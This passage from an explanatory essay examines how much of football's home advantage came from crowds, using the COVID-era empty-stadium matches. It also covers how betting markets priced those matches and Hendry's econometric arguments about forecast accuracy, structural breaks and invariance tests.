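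Shots show a similar mismatch. With crowds, home teams in 2019/20 took 2.4 more shots per match than visitors, but without crowds they took only 1.0 more, a much steeper drop than the one in goals. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that fans may urge their team to shoot from unpromising positions, which would mean the lost shots were mostly poor. But Cross and Uhrig found that home advantage in *expected goals*, which weights each shot by its chance of going in, also fell by more than half. It would have fallen much less if only poor shots had disappeared.

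### Evidence from before the pandemic

The great advantage of Reade and colleagues' 160 closed-door matches is that the crowd was missing but ordinary life continued. The teams in these matches were an unusual selection, so the researchers compared 97 of the matches with 183 others between the same teams at the same ground within two years. In this sample, home advantage was 0.235 goals lower without a crowd, or 0.127 goals lower after they allowed for the teams' current strength and the choice of referee.

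This is almost exactly what the half-and-half forecaster predicted, but the 95 percent interval, about −0.15 to 0.41, includes all three forecasts. The fall in visitors' yellow cards, by contrast, was still significant after the same adjustments.

Derbies between clubs that share a stadium provide the opposite experiment, because the ground favors neither team but the designated home team has more supporters present. If the effects of the crowd and the ground add up, the home advantage in these derbies plus the home advantage in ghost games should equal the usual home advantage. Ponzo and Scoppa attribute 60 percent of the usual advantage to the crowd, so 40 percent should remain in an empty ground, but most of the 2020 estimates are higher. Derby crowds may be unusually loud, or the samples may be too small for the estimates to add up exactly. Van de Ven used the same kinds of matches and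 found no role for crowds.

Wunderlich and colleagues examined 5,624 amateur matches in a very low German division that attracts almost no spectators. Home teams earned 0.36 more points per match than visitors, compared with 0.32 in the professional ghost games. Some home advantage therefore survives without a crowd, although its sources may differ between amateur and professional football. Amateur teams travel only short distances, but their pitches vary more in size and surface, so familiarity probably matters more.

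### What else changed in 2020

Each of the pandemic's other changes could have made the crowd effect look larger or smaller than it was. Researchers have raised most of the following possibilities, but few have measured them.

| Change | How it could mimic a crowd effect | How it could mask one |
|---|---|---|
| Matches moved into summer | Visiting teams may do better in warm weather | Heat may make travel more tiring |
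| A crowded calendar | Home teams may score less in midweek | Visitors have less time to recover from travel |
| Five substitutes instead of three | Fresh players help a tired visiting team | Strong squads gain most, and may have more home matches left |
| Months without matches and limited training | Home players lose some familiarity with their ground | Unfit visitors cope worse with travel |
| Quarantine and hygiene rules | The home ground feels less like home | Away trips become more awkward |
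| Players avoid close contact | Fewer fouls give referees fewer chances to favor the home team | More protective referees punish more fouls, which leaves more room for bias |

*During and after COVID-19* (Schank, Voigt and Orthey, 2024) measured some of these effects in the Bundesliga. Visiting teams scored about 0.27 more goals at 15–25°C than at 5–15°C. Home teams scored 0.25 fewer goals from Monday to Thursday than on Saturdays. The ghost games of spring 2020 were played in warmer weather than usual and more often in midweek.

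In their baseline model, German home advantage fell by 0.52 goals that spring. When they added ordinary features of the matches (the weather, the weekday, European fixtures and changes of coach), their estimates for home and away goals implied a fall of only 0.31. That removes about two-fifths of the apparent crowd effect, though both figures have wide margins of error. The researchers emphasize that a fall remains after the adjustment, and the adjusted estimate is still far larger than those from most other leagues.

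The ideal comparison would be a similar league that played in full stadiums during the pandemic. Belarus's top division kept playing in front of unrestricted crowds that spring, but Wunderlich and colleagues knew of no league of comparable standard that had done the same.

### What happened when supporters returned

Without a comparison league, a reversal is the next best check. If the absence of supporters lowered home advantage, home advantage should have stayed low while the grounds were empty and recovered when supporters returned.

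Home advantage in the Bundesliga appeared to recover before the supporters returned. Schank and colleagues followed the league from 2016/17 to 2023/24. Home advantage collapsed in spring 2020, but in 2020/21 it was within 0.01 goals of its 2018/19 level, even though nearly all the grounds were still empty. It was much the same after the supporters returned. The researchers suggest that teams may have become used to silence, or that something other than the crowd caused the original fall. But there may have been no full recovery to explain, because the estimate for 2020/21 has a standard error of 0.16 goals, and home advantage could still have been 0.3 goals below normal that season.

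England showed the opposite pattern. Benz and Lopez found a slight rise in the Premier League's home advantage in the summer of 2020, but Jackson, in *Home advantage what's changed since Covid*, found none in 2020/21. Small samples are a better explanation for both countries' results than adaptation to empty grounds, because it is hard to see why English teams would have had the opposite experience to German teams.

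Home advantage was steadier across the ten leagues that Sors and colleagues studied. Home wins exceeded away wins by 8.7 percentage points in the ghost games of 2019/20 and by 9.0 points in 2020/21, so home advantage did not generally recover while the grounds were empty. This is some of the best evidence that the crowd mattered, because home advantage was still low in the second season, after the summer heat, the long layoff and the half-finished fixture lists had gone.

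Evidence from the return of crowds is more limited. In the first 70 Premier League matches of 2021/22, home teams won 40 percent and visitors 31 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Home advantage returns with crowds in Premier League* (2021). Visitors had won 46 percent at the same stage a year earlier. This 15-point drop is in the direction expected if crowds help home teams, but with samples this small, its standard error is about 8 points.

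Liu, Battaglia and Wu (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 on English Football Premier League*, estimated home advantage in the Premier League at 0.37 before the pandemic, 0.15 during it and 0.85 afterward, on a log-odds scale where zero means no advantage. If the crowd's return only restored what its absence had removed, the last estimate should be near 0.37. But the 0.85 estimate comes from about 90 matches among ten clubs in a single season, so chance probably explains much of it. The pandemic period also includes many matches with spectators, which blurs the contrast between matches with and without crowds.

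*Two Years of COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Brazil's top division, found that home advantage increased when limited numbers of supporters returned in 2021, though the timing within the season may have contributed. In the Bundesliga of 2021/22, Schank and colleagues found that home teams did about 0.56 goals better in grounds between a quarter and three-quarters full than in fuller ones. They suggest that supporters affect teams more when the teams have become unused to them. If so, a forecaster that assigns crowds a single fixed effect would be wrong about the months of reopening, even if it was right about empty and full stadiums. The Bundesliga estimate comes from part of one season, however, and needs confirmation elsewhere.

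### A target for the three forecasters

The full 2020/21 season is the best basis for a target because its fixtures were balanced and it had nearly 4,000 matches. The gap between home and away wins was 36 percent smaller than in the part of 2019/20 with crowds, and 47 percent smaller than in the five seasons before 2019/20. In Wunderlich and colleagues' models, home advantage fell by almost the same share in goals as in points, so it seems reasonable to apply these percentages to goals. If total home advantage is 0.26 goals, the crowd effect would be 0.09 to 0.12 goals.

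The half-and-half forecaster predicted a fall of 0.13 goals, which is well within the allowed error of 0.065, while the crowd-only forecaster's 0.26 is far outside it. The ground-only forecaster missed by 0.09 to 0.12 goals, but this verdict is less certain because random variation in the results widens the plausible range to about 0.02 to 0.17. Allowing for other changes during the pandemic would widen it further. The results are therefore enough to rule out the crowd-only forecast, but not to rank a predicted fall of 0.07 goals against one of 0.14.

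## How betting markets priced the empty stadiums

Betting odds are forecasts that people back with money, and in 2020 everyone who set odds or placed bets knew which matches would have no spectators. The market therefore faced much the same test as the ground-only, half-and-half and crowd-only forecasters. Researchers who studied the first months in Germany concluded that the market had failed. Others, who followed four leagues for more than a year, found that it had correctly cut its estimate of home advantage by about half. Much of the disagreement arises because a few dozen football matches provide little evidence.

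### From odds to an expected margin

European bookmakers quote decimal odds, which give the total payout per unit bet. A successful €100 bet at odds of 2.50 returns €250, including the stake, so the bet would be fair if the team had a 1/2.50, or 40 percent, chance of winning. The inverses of the odds for a home win, a draw and an away win add up to more than 1, because bookmakers keep a margin. Researchers usually remove the margin by dividing by the total:

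implied probability of a home win = (1/home odds) ÷ (1/home odds + 1/draw odds + 1/away odds)

Suppose the odds are 2.10, 3.40 and 3.60. Their inverses are 0.476, 0.294 and 0.278, which add up to 1.048. Dividing each inverse by that total gives implied probabilities of 45.4, 28.1 and 26.5 percent. The margin is 4.8 percent, about the Bundesliga average in 2019/20.

These probabilities are slightly biased. *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) found that in 84,230 European matches, a $1 bet returned $0.83 on average when the implied probability was around 14 percent, but $0.98 when it was around 63 percent. The odds therefore overstate the chances of outsiders, which is called the *favorite-longshot bias*. This bias complicates any study of bets on visiting teams, because visitors are more often the outsiders.

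In an *Asian handicap* bet, the weaker team gets a head start in goals. A bet on a home team with a handicap of −1.5 wins only if the team wins by at least two goals. At −1, the bookmaker refunds the stake if the team wins by one. Quarter-goal handicaps split the stake, so half of a bet at −1.25 goes on −1 and half on −1.5. Bookmakers choose a handicap that makes both sides of the bet roughly equally likely to win, so it is close to the margin they expect. Averaging the handicaps over many matches, after allowing for team strength, gives the market's estimate of home advantage in goals.

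This market is also a good place to look for informed forecasts. The specialist, low-margin bookmakers that dominate it accept bets from professionals and use them to set their odds, and Hegarty and Whelan found no favorite-longshot bias in it. But the handicap is a somewhat coarse measure, because it moves in steps of a quarter of a goal. Whelan (2026), in *Betting with a Point Spread*, explains that bookmakers respond to news by changing the odds on each side and leaving the handicap alone. A cut of 0.13 goals, about half a step, will show up in an average over many matches, but some late changes of opinion will appear only in the odds.

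### The case that the market failed

The Bundesliga restarted before the other big leagues, so it supplied the first evidence. In *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga*, Deutscher, Winkelmann and Ötting (2020) compared the 83 ghost games of 2019/20 with earlier matches back to 2014. Home teams won 33 percent of the ghost games and visitors won 45 percent. Betting the same amount on every visiting team would have made a profit of 14.7 percent, while betting on every home team would have lost 33.8 percent. The profit did not depend on a few wins by outsiders, since visitors won 19 of the 39 matches that the odds rated as fairly even and home teams won 9.

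Deutscher and colleagues also tested whether the odds fully accounted for the empty grounds. In an *efficient* market, prices already reflect all public information, so knowing that a ground was empty should not improve a forecast based on the implied probability. In their regression, it improved the forecast considerably. By the model's estimates, a home team with an implied probability of 40 percent won about 41 percent of the time late in earlier seasons, and a visiting team with the same implied probability won about 37 percent. In the ghost games, the figures were about 28 and 50 percent. The error did not shrink noticeably over the nine rounds.

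The profit is weaker evidence than it looks. Visitors won 37 of the 83 matches, so the winning bets must have paid an average of 2.57 times the stake. Even if every winning bet had paid that amount, the return would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, about as large as the profit. Backing visitors had also made 5.5 percent earlier in the same season, when crowds were present. Backing home teams had made 6.2 percent in the closing rounds of the previous five seasons.

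The regression is more persuasive because its key coefficient is 3.2 times its standard error. But it counts every match twice, as Scoppa's study of the ghost games does, and correcting for this would lower the ratio to roughly 2.5. *Efficient prediction markets*, a dissertation that reviews 40 years of research on betting strategies, argues that the profitable strategies collectively look like chance results, and recommends a threshold of 3 for this ratio.

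In *Are sports betting markets semistrong efficient?*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the top European leagues. Bookmakers overestimated home teams' chances in the first period of ghost games, and so did betting exchanges, where bettors bet against one another. A strategy that exploited the error made money for more than a month. However, the result came mainly from the Bundesliga, so the study largely repeats the earlier evidence.

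*COVID-19, Home Advantage in Professional Soccer, and Betting Market Efficiency* (Fischer and Haucap, 2021) covers 776 matches played with few or no spectators in Germany's top two divisions through the end of the 2020/21 season. Fischer and Haucap estimated that Bundesliga odds overstated the home team's chance of winning by 16.5 percentage points on the first matchday without fans. The gap then narrowed by about 0.7 points per matchday and disappeared after about 23 matchdays. Betting on the away team returned 16.2 percent in the 2019/20 matches without spectators but lost 15.7 percent the following season.

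Bookmakers did little to close this gap. After controlling for team strength and other match features, Fischer and Haucap found that the implied probability of a home win fell by about 2 percentage points when the crowds left, while the implied probability of an away win rose by 3.6. Deutscher and colleagues therefore overstated the case in saying that bookmakers had not changed their pricing. Both probabilities then stayed almost constant, and the gap closed because home teams started winning again. In the second division, the odds also moved against home teams, but those teams did slightly better without fans than with them. Betting on the home team there returned 11.7 percent in the 2019/20 ghost games.

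Fischer and Haucap treat this lack of movement as a failure of the market. Bookmakers had little experience of empty grounds, so they should have learned from each round, yet a round with surprisingly few home wins had no detectable effect on later odds. Fischer and Haucap suspect that bettors were more responsible for this than bookmakers. At least one of the six bookmakers they examined probably noticed the results, and a bookmaker can profit by leaving the odds alone while customers back home teams out of habit. Meier and colleagues' finding about exchanges fits this explanation, since bettors set the prices there. But the odds would also have stayed the same if bookmakers had started with a good estimate and kept to it through a run of unusual results.

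### Four leagues over a longer period

Hegarty and Whelan argue for this second reading. Of the 4,338 matches in their data, 1,783 had no spectators and 79 had a greatly reduced crowd, which makes 1,862 in all. They fitted the same equation twice:

home margin = constant + effect of an empty ground + effect of the difference in team strength + league differences

One version used the actual goal difference as the home margin, and the other used the margin implied by the Asian handicap. Team strength was measured with ratings that the website FiveThirtyEight updated throughout each season.

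| | Actual results | Asian handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage with crowds, England (goals) | 0.259 | 0.313 |
| Fall without crowds (goals) | 0.128 | 0.153 |
| Standard error of the fall | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| Fall as a share of home advantage | 49% | 49% |

The market's cut to the handicap was 0.025 goals larger than the fall in results, but that difference is only half the standard error of the fall in results. As proportions, the two falls were almost identical. The handicap estimate is much more precise because luck during a match doesn't affect the handicap. The equation explains 89 percent of the variation in handicaps but only 21 percent in results.

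Hegarty and Whelan then repeated the analysis as the ghost games accumulated, adding 40 matches at a time. Over the first 40, the handicaps implied that home advantage had fallen by about 0.10 goals, and every later estimate was between 0.10 and 0.16. Estimates based on match results varied far more. The first was close to the market's, but those after 80 and 120 matches implied a fall of more than 0.5 goals, which would have made playing at home a clear disadvantage. The handicaps changed little in response, and over the following weeks the estimate from results returned toward 0.13.

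Most of the deviation came from Germany, where home teams won only 11 of the first 54 matches after the restart. Judging by Deutscher and colleagues' figures, the odds implied about 22 home wins. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, but picking out the strangest stretch in four leagues will turn up something unlikely. The other 29 Bundesliga matches played in empty stadiums that season produced 16 home wins, more than the odds implied.

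To reconcile the earlier findings with these, Hegarty and Whelan point out that Deutscher and colleagues' data ended in the summer of 2020 and that Meier and colleagues claimed only a temporary error. They accept Fischer and Haucap's finding that home advantage recovered while the odds did not change, but interpret it as match results converging on the estimate already reflected in the odds.

They also ran their own efficiency test, adding an empty-ground term to an equation that predicts wins from the bookmakers' probabilities. A negative value means that the odds overrated home teams in empty grounds. The term was −0.54 (standard error 0.25) after the first 40 matches and −0.04 (standard error 0.04) over all the matches. It was significant again after 940 matches, so the evidence of an error did not disappear after the first few weekends, but it was not significant at any point they checked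 when they left out the Bundesliga.

Hegarty and Whelan concede that the market may have failed at first, if the new conditions briefly gave visiting teams an advantage over home teams. They think chance is the more likely explanation, because home teams still had shorter journeys and a familiar ground. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since two months without matches could also have weakened that familiarity.

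Hegarty (2021), in *Information and price efficiency in the absence of home crowd advantage*, made a stronger claim that is harder to accept: betting markets forecast better once the crowds had gone. The handicap explained 4.6 percentage points more of the variation in goal difference in 754 matches behind closed doors than in the 754 matches before them. But this measure ignores constant errors, so it would be the same if every handicap had overrated the home team by half a goal. The significance test also treats 1,000 random resamplings of the same matches as 1,000 independent observations, which makes almost any difference look significant.

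### How many matches it takes

The published standard errors make it possible to calculate what a given number of matches can show. For a comparison of ghost games with ordinary matches, the standard error of the fall is approximately

standard error = σ × √(1/number of ghost games + 1/number of matches with crowds)

Here σ is the typical distance between a match's actual and expected margins. Hegarty and Whelan's standard error of 0.0503, from 1,862 ghost games and 2,476 matches with crowds, gives a σ of about 1.64 goals.

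| Ghost games | Standard error if the earlier home advantage is known exactly | Standard error against 2,476 matches with crowds | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.22 | 0.23 | ±0.44 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.08 | ±0.16 |
| 1,862 | 0.04 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |

After 54 matches, the margin of error is more than three times the 0.13-goal fall in home advantage that researchers were trying to measure. A true fall of that size could easily have looked like a rise in home advantage or its complete disappearance. Even 500 matches, more than a full Bundesliga season, are too few to reliably distinguish it from no fall.

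With all 1,862 matches, the 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 0.03 to 0.23 goals. This excludes the ground-only forecaster's 0 and the crowd-only forecaster's 0.26. It includes the market's 0.153, but it also includes 0.05 and 0.20. The results are therefore consistent with the market's figure, but they are weaker evidence of its accuracy than the closeness of 0.153 to the observed 0.128 suggests.

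Suppose one forecaster predicts the full fall of 0.128 goals and another predicts half of it, 0.064. To have an 80 percent chance of telling them apart at the usual 5 percent significance level, the gap between them must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80 percent chance). The standard error must then be no larger than 0.064 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.023 goals, which requires

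(1.64 ÷ 0.0229)² ≈ 5,100 ghost games.

The four leagues together play 1,446 matches a season, so their grounds would have had to stay empty for about three and a half seasons.

Even this assumes we know the earlier home advantage exactly. If we estimate it from the 2,476 matches with crowds, no number of ghost games is enough, because the matches with crowds alone contribute a standard error of 0.033. With equal numbers of matches with and without crowds, the comparison would need more than 10,000 of each. Researchers can add earlier seasons or other leagues, but home advantage drifts over time and may differ between countries.

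### Whether the market should have learned faster

The same figures let us calculate how strongly bookmakers should have reacted to the early results. Suppose they started with an estimated fall of 0.14 goals and had good reason to think it accurate to within about 0.07. Eighty matches then produced a fall of 0.5 goals, with a standard error of 0.19. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, so the new results get about an eighth of the weight and the estimate rises only to 0.18. The market's estimate never exceeded 0.16, so it moved slightly too little by this standard. Fischer and Haucap's tests would have had little power to detect a correct adjustment that small.

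The calculation changes if bookmakers had less reason for confidence. The most relevant evidence in May 2020 was the small set of earlier closed-door matches, for which Hegarty and Whelan cite a standard error of 0.15 goals on the fall in home advantage. Bookmakers relying only on that evidence should have raised their estimate to about 0.28 after the same 80 matches, but they did not. Either they had other grounds for confidence, such as private data or a good understanding of how crowds affect matches, or they were stubborn and turned out to be right.

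This steadiness is good evidence against re-learning, because a market that fitted its estimate to the new results would have followed them toward 0.5 and back. The market's first estimate is not strictly foresight, though, since it is an average across 40 matches, and bookmakers priced most of them after seeing some results.

### Basketball and American sports

De Angelis and Reade (2022), in *Home advantage and mispricing in indoor sports' ghost games*, studied 27,691 European basketball matches in ten leagues between 2004 and early 2021, of which 1,026 had no fans or very few. Home teams won 61.1 percent of matches before the pandemic and 56.0 percent of the ghost games. Basketball has no draws, so a 50 percent win rate would mean no home advantage. By that measure, home advantage fell by nearly half.

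Bookmakers lowered the implied probability of a home win by about 3.5 percentage points in ghost games, the matches played without fans. They made the cut at once, and its size did not vary significantly with the number of ghost games a team had already played. In a model where the effect can change with each further ghost game, the initial cut was 5.2 points. De Angelis and Reade found no significant difference in the bookmakers' forecast errors between ghost games and matches with fans, even in each team's first three home ghost games.

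This test could have detected a complete failure to adjust the odds. In its simplest version, the odds overrated home teams in ghost games by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. If bookmakers had left their odds unchanged, the error would have been nearly 5 points, or four standard errors. If they had made only half the necessary cut, the test might not have detected the remaining error.

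De Angelis and Reade suggest that bookmakers may have been ready for basketball's return because it resumed later than football. If so, bookmakers learned from football's matches without crowds. To apply that lesson to basketball, they would still have needed some idea of what the two sports have in common, which a forecaster that only refitted its football numbers would lack.

*How Much of 'Home Field Advantage' Comes from the Fans?* (Krieger and Davis, 2022) compared point spreads in American football, the equivalent of handicaps, with those of earlier seasons. The spreads implied that spectators account for roughly half of home advantage. They were fairly accurate, and strategies that bet that the market had reduced home advantage too little or too much failed.

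However, the spreads kept changing during the season. An analysis by the NFL (2021) found that the home advantage in betting prices averaged 1.8 points in the first seven weeks and 0.9 in the next seven, compared with more than 2.3 the year before. *Betting Market Efficiency during the COVID Crisis*, a thesis on the same season, also describes spreads adapting as the results came in. The average for the whole season can therefore be accurate even if the market did much of its adjusting after seeing results, so the NFL is weaker evidence of foresight than European football.

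Crowds may have contributed little to home advantage in baseball. Losak and Sabel (2021), in *Baseball Home Field Advantage Without Fans in the Stands*, found no significant difference in home advantage between 2019 and 2020, when teams played the whole regular season without fans, and betting markets seemed to respond efficiently. Baseball could in principle expose a bookmaker who simply halved home advantage in every sport, but the 2020 season had only 60 games per team, probably too few to detect such a mistake.

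The most striking failure was in the NBA, the American basketball league. Qureshi and Zaman (2021), in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Sports Betting Markets*, calculated that backing the underdog in every game from the restart in July 2020 to the end of that season would have returned 16.7 percent. They found nothing comparable in the other major American sports. They suggest that the missing audiences were responsible, but their test cannot show this because it pools home and visiting underdogs, and losing the crowd should help only the visitors. The NBA also finished that season in an isolated "bubble" where no team was really at home, and positive COVID tests kept some leading players out of games. The market may have misjudged any of these changes.

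### Whether the market knew what crowds do

In a short summary of their paper, Hegarty and Whelan conclude that bookmakers worked out the right answer to a very complex pricing question with very little evidence. The bookmakers may have understood the effect of crowds, or they may have made a lucky guess. Someone with no idea whether crowds explained all of home advantage or none of it might also have halved it.

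In Italy's Serie A, the market priced in about the same fall in home advantage as elsewhere, but the results showed almost no fall. Hegarty and Whelan infer that bookmakers drew on evidence from all the leagues instead of reacting to each one separately. That was probably sensible, because the Italian results alone were too noisy to rule out the market's figure. With 510 ghost games and 630 ordinary matches, the standard error for Italy is about 0.10 goals, so a measured fall of zero is only about 1.6 standard errors from that figure. If the true fall had been 0.153 goals in all four leagues, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of at least one league showing no fall.

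Serie A therefore doesn't prove the market wrong, but it doesn't show that bookmakers understood the effect of crowds either. They would have kept the cut in Italy whether they believed that crowds work the same way everywhere or had applied a flat discount to every home team without thinking about crowds.

The overall success does little to distinguish these two bookmakers. A forecaster who knew nothing about crowds might cut home advantage, which started at 0.26 goals, by a random fraction from none to all of it. That forecast would land in the range the results allow, 0.03 to 0.23 goals, about three-quarters of the time. A forecaster with the right mechanism would land there about 95 percent of the time. An observer who had thought it 30 percent likely that the market had captured the mechanism should therefore raise that probability to only about 35 percent.

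Differences between clubs are more informative, because a flat discount would treat all clubs alike. Fischer and Haucap found that Bundesliga odds moved further against home teams that were used to fuller stadiums. In the second division, they moved further against clubs with a large share of standing places, which the economists treat as a sign of a lively atmosphere. We would expect both patterns if bookmakers or bettors were thinking about the crowd. But the odds also moved against home teams with expensive players in one division and in favor of them in the other, which no simple account of crowds predicts. Fischer and Haucap tested many factors, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

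If bookmakers had already priced a match when the league announced that it would close the grounds, comparing the odds before and after the announcement would allow a contrastive evaluation of the market. The change in the odds would show the market's estimate of the crowd's effect on that match.

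## Choosing between forecast accuracy and stable relationships as the score

Most studies of the betting markets scored bookmakers on accuracy, by comparing their odds or handicaps with the results. The case for scoring any forecaster this way after a break assumes that a model containing the true causes will hold up better than one without them. David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, has argued since the 1990s, with Michael Clements, Grayham Mizon and others, that this assumption is unsafe.

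*On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) starts from the case where economists know the process that generates the data, the process never changes, and their model matches it. In that case, a causal model forecasts at least as well as any purely statistical rule. A wrong model can still forecast about as well as expected if the process stays the same. But if the process changes and the model is partly wrong, nobody can prove that causal variables will forecast better than non-causal ones.

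One example is an imaginary economy in which the exchange rate alone determines national output until, without the forecaster's knowledge, the interest rate alone starts to determine it. Last period's output never affects this period's output. Yet repeating last period's output as the forecast can give a less biased result than using a model that includes the correct cause.

### A causal model that loses to a naive rule

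Suppose that an outcome *y* depends on a cause *x*:

*y* = *m* + *b* × *x* + noise

The noise has variance 1, *b* is 2, and *x* stays fixed for now. Then *m* falls from 10 to 6 for a reason that no model includes. This is a *location shift*, a break that moves the average level of the outcome. One forecaster knows the causal equation exactly but keeps using the old *m*. Another knows nothing about *x* and always predicts that *y* will equal its last value.

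| Period | Mean squared error of the causal model | Mean squared error of repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1 | 2 |
| First period after the fall | 17 | 18 |
| Each later period | 17 | 2 |

The causal model now overpredicts by 4 on average, so its mean squared error is 4² + 1 = 17. The naive rule is also off by 4 on average for one period, but then its mean squared error returns to its usual 2, which includes the noise from both the current period and the last one.

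Over a longer record, the winner depends on how quickly the causal forecaster corrects *m*. If one such fall occurs every 100 periods, the naive rule accumulates a total squared error of 216 on average. A causal forecaster who takes *n* periods to correct *m* accumulates 100 + 16*n*, and so wins only if the correction takes seven periods or fewer. The value of *b* doesn't affect this comparison.

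But only the causal model can predict what happens if somebody changes *x*. If they raise *x* by 3, *y* will rise by 6. The causal model still gets the level wrong by 4 but predicts the change correctly, while the naive rule predicts no change.

*Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) therefore recommends starting from the naive forecast and adding the causal model's estimate of the effect of any known policy change. Here, the combined forecast is the last value of *y* plus *b* times the change in *x*, which brings the mean squared error back to 2. Averaging the two forecasts would generally work less well, because the average keeps half of each model's bias.

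In this example, the causal forecaster could get the same numbers by adding the model's latest error to its next forecast, a routine adjustment called an *intercept correction*. As long as *x* stays fixed, the corrected forecast is equally accurate whether the forecaster uses a value of 2, 0 or −5 for *b*. Good accuracy after the fall in *m* therefore shows that the forecaster adapts quickly, but not whether it has the effect of *x* right.

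### Why location shifts dominate forecast errors

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, divides a forecast error into eight parts. Two come from changes in the world, one in the variables' long-run averages and one in their dynamics, meaning how each period's values affect the next. Four more arise when the modeler chooses the wrong form for the averages or the dynamics, or estimates either imprecisely. The last two are the unpredictable shocks that build up over the forecast period and mistakes in measuring the starting point.

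Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, apply the same approach to a single variable. In simplified form, with other influences left out, the variable follows

*y* = θ + ρ × (last *y* − θ) + noise

where θ is the long-run average and ρ is the share of any deviation from that average that carries over into the next period. Suppose a break changes these to θ\* and ρ\*. If the model was sound beforehand, the average error of the next forecast is approximately

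(1 − ρ\*) × (θ\* − θ)

If the average hasn't moved, the expected forecast error is zero, however much ρ has changed. A change in ρ multiplies the last deviation from the average, which is above zero about as often as below it, so the errors cancel out on average. Leaving out a relevant variable also makes forecasts less precise without biasing them, as long as that variable's average stays the same. Mistakes in the estimated average or the starting data can bias forecasts. Careful modeling and better data can remove those mistakes, but nobody can remove an unexpected location shift in advance.

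Hendry and Mizon's simulations show that the size of a forecast failure can be a misleading guide to how much the parameters changed. They cut ρ from 0.8 to 0.4, which did little harm when the long-run average was zero. When they added a constant of 10 to the equation, the same cut lowered the long-run average from 50 to about 17, and the forecasts failed badly. By the formula, the first forecast would be about 20 too high. They then left a relevant variable out of the model, again halved ρ, and raised the constant from 10 to 50. These changes offset each other, so the average stayed at 100 and the forecasts held up well. Different combinations of parameter changes also produced nearly identical failures, so even a clear failure does not show which parameters changed.

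Real forecasting records fit this account. Hendry and Mizon compared forecasts of British GDP from 2008 made by a standard model, which predicts a return to the old average, and by a rule that used only the latest GDP growth rate and half its latest change. The rule's typical error over the first five quarters was roughly half the model's, although the rule contained no theory of the financial crisis.

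The choice of forecast horizon can also reverse a ranking. Hendry cites a study of the Norwegian central bank's model, which did well in a single 12-quarter forecast when given the true future values of its outside variables. A simple rule that assumed the latest growth rates would continue did worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three four-quarter forecasts, the simple rule did best more often than any other method, because more of its forecasts started after a break.

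### When a failed forecast counts against a theory

Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, compare economic forecast failures with Apollo 13. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon, which made NASA's forecast of the arrival time badly wrong. The error didn't refute Newton's laws, and NASA used the same laws and forecasting methods to bring the astronauts home. The paper also gives an example of a failure that does count against Newtonian theory, which wrongly predicts that clocks on fast-moving satellites will keep the same time as clocks on Earth.

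The explosion had nothing to do with gravity, whereas the clocks tested something that Newton's theory and its rival predicted differently. The ghost games fall between these cases. Much of the fall in home advantage probably came from the missing crowd. Everyone knew about that cause in advance, and the half-and-half forecaster included it, so the forecaster's accuracy is some evidence that it had the right crowd effect. But summer heat and extra substitutes may also have shifted home advantage, just as the fall in *m* shifted *y*. A rule that averaged the latest home margins would eventually have adapted to the combined effect of all these changes without representing any of them.

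### Testing whether the relationship stayed the same

Instead of scoring accuracy, we can check whether the relationship between cause and outcome survives a change in the cause's own behavior. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983), in *Exogeneity*, gave this property a name. Suppose one model describes how *x* behaves and another describes how *y* depends on *x*. Then *x* is *super exogenous* if two conditions hold:

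- The model of *y* given *x* is enough to learn the parameters of interest, because they have no built-in link to the parameters of the model of *x*. Econometricians call this *weak exogeneity*.
- Those parameters stay the same when somebody changes how *x* behaves.

The second condition is a form of invariance. Like Haavelmo's autonomy, it can hold only for a specified class of changes, as Hendry and Santos note in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (2010).

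To see how super exogeneity can fail, suppose that people respond to the value of *x* they expect, while the economist uses the value that actually occurs. Each unit of expected *x* raises *y* by *c*, but a regression on actual *x* finds a slope of *b*. If people expect the average value of *x*, Castle and colleagues' version of the problem becomes

expected *y* given *x* = constant + (*c* − *b*) × average *x* + *b* × *x*

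As long as the average of *x* stays the same, the middle term looks like part of the constant. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 2, and the average of *x* rises by 5. The regression predicts that *y* will rise by 10, but *y* rises by only 5. The model of *y* then has an unexplained drop of 5, starting when *x* shifted. If *c* and *b* were equal, there would be no drop.

Castle and colleagues turn this into a test with two stages:

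1. Model *x* from its own past and the past of *y*, and search for dates when its average shifted. For every date in the sample, the program creates a *step indicator*, a variable equal to 1 up to that date and 0 afterward. There are as many indicators as observations, so the program tries them in blocks and keeps those that are statistically significant. This method is called *step-indicator saturation*.
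2. Add the surviving indicators to the model of *y* given *x* and test whether they jointly improve it. If *x* is super exogenous, *x* itself already accounts for its effect on *y*, so the indicators should add nothing.

The researchers simulated samples of 100 observations in which the average of *x* shifted after the 80th. When the relationship was invariant, the test wrongly rejected invariance about 1 percent of the time, as intended. The next table shows how often the test detected a failure of invariance.

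| Shift in the average of *x* | *c* and *b* differ by 0.25 | Differ by 0.5 | Differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 13% | 57% | 91% |
| 2 standard deviations | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 standard deviations | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The test works well when the cause shifts a lot and the relationship is badly wrong, but a pass in the top-left case is very weak evidence that the relationship is invariant. If an observer starts with a 30 percent belief that a relationship is invariant, passing a test that catches only 13 percent of failures raises that to about 33 percent, while passing one that catches 91 percent raises it to about 83 percent.

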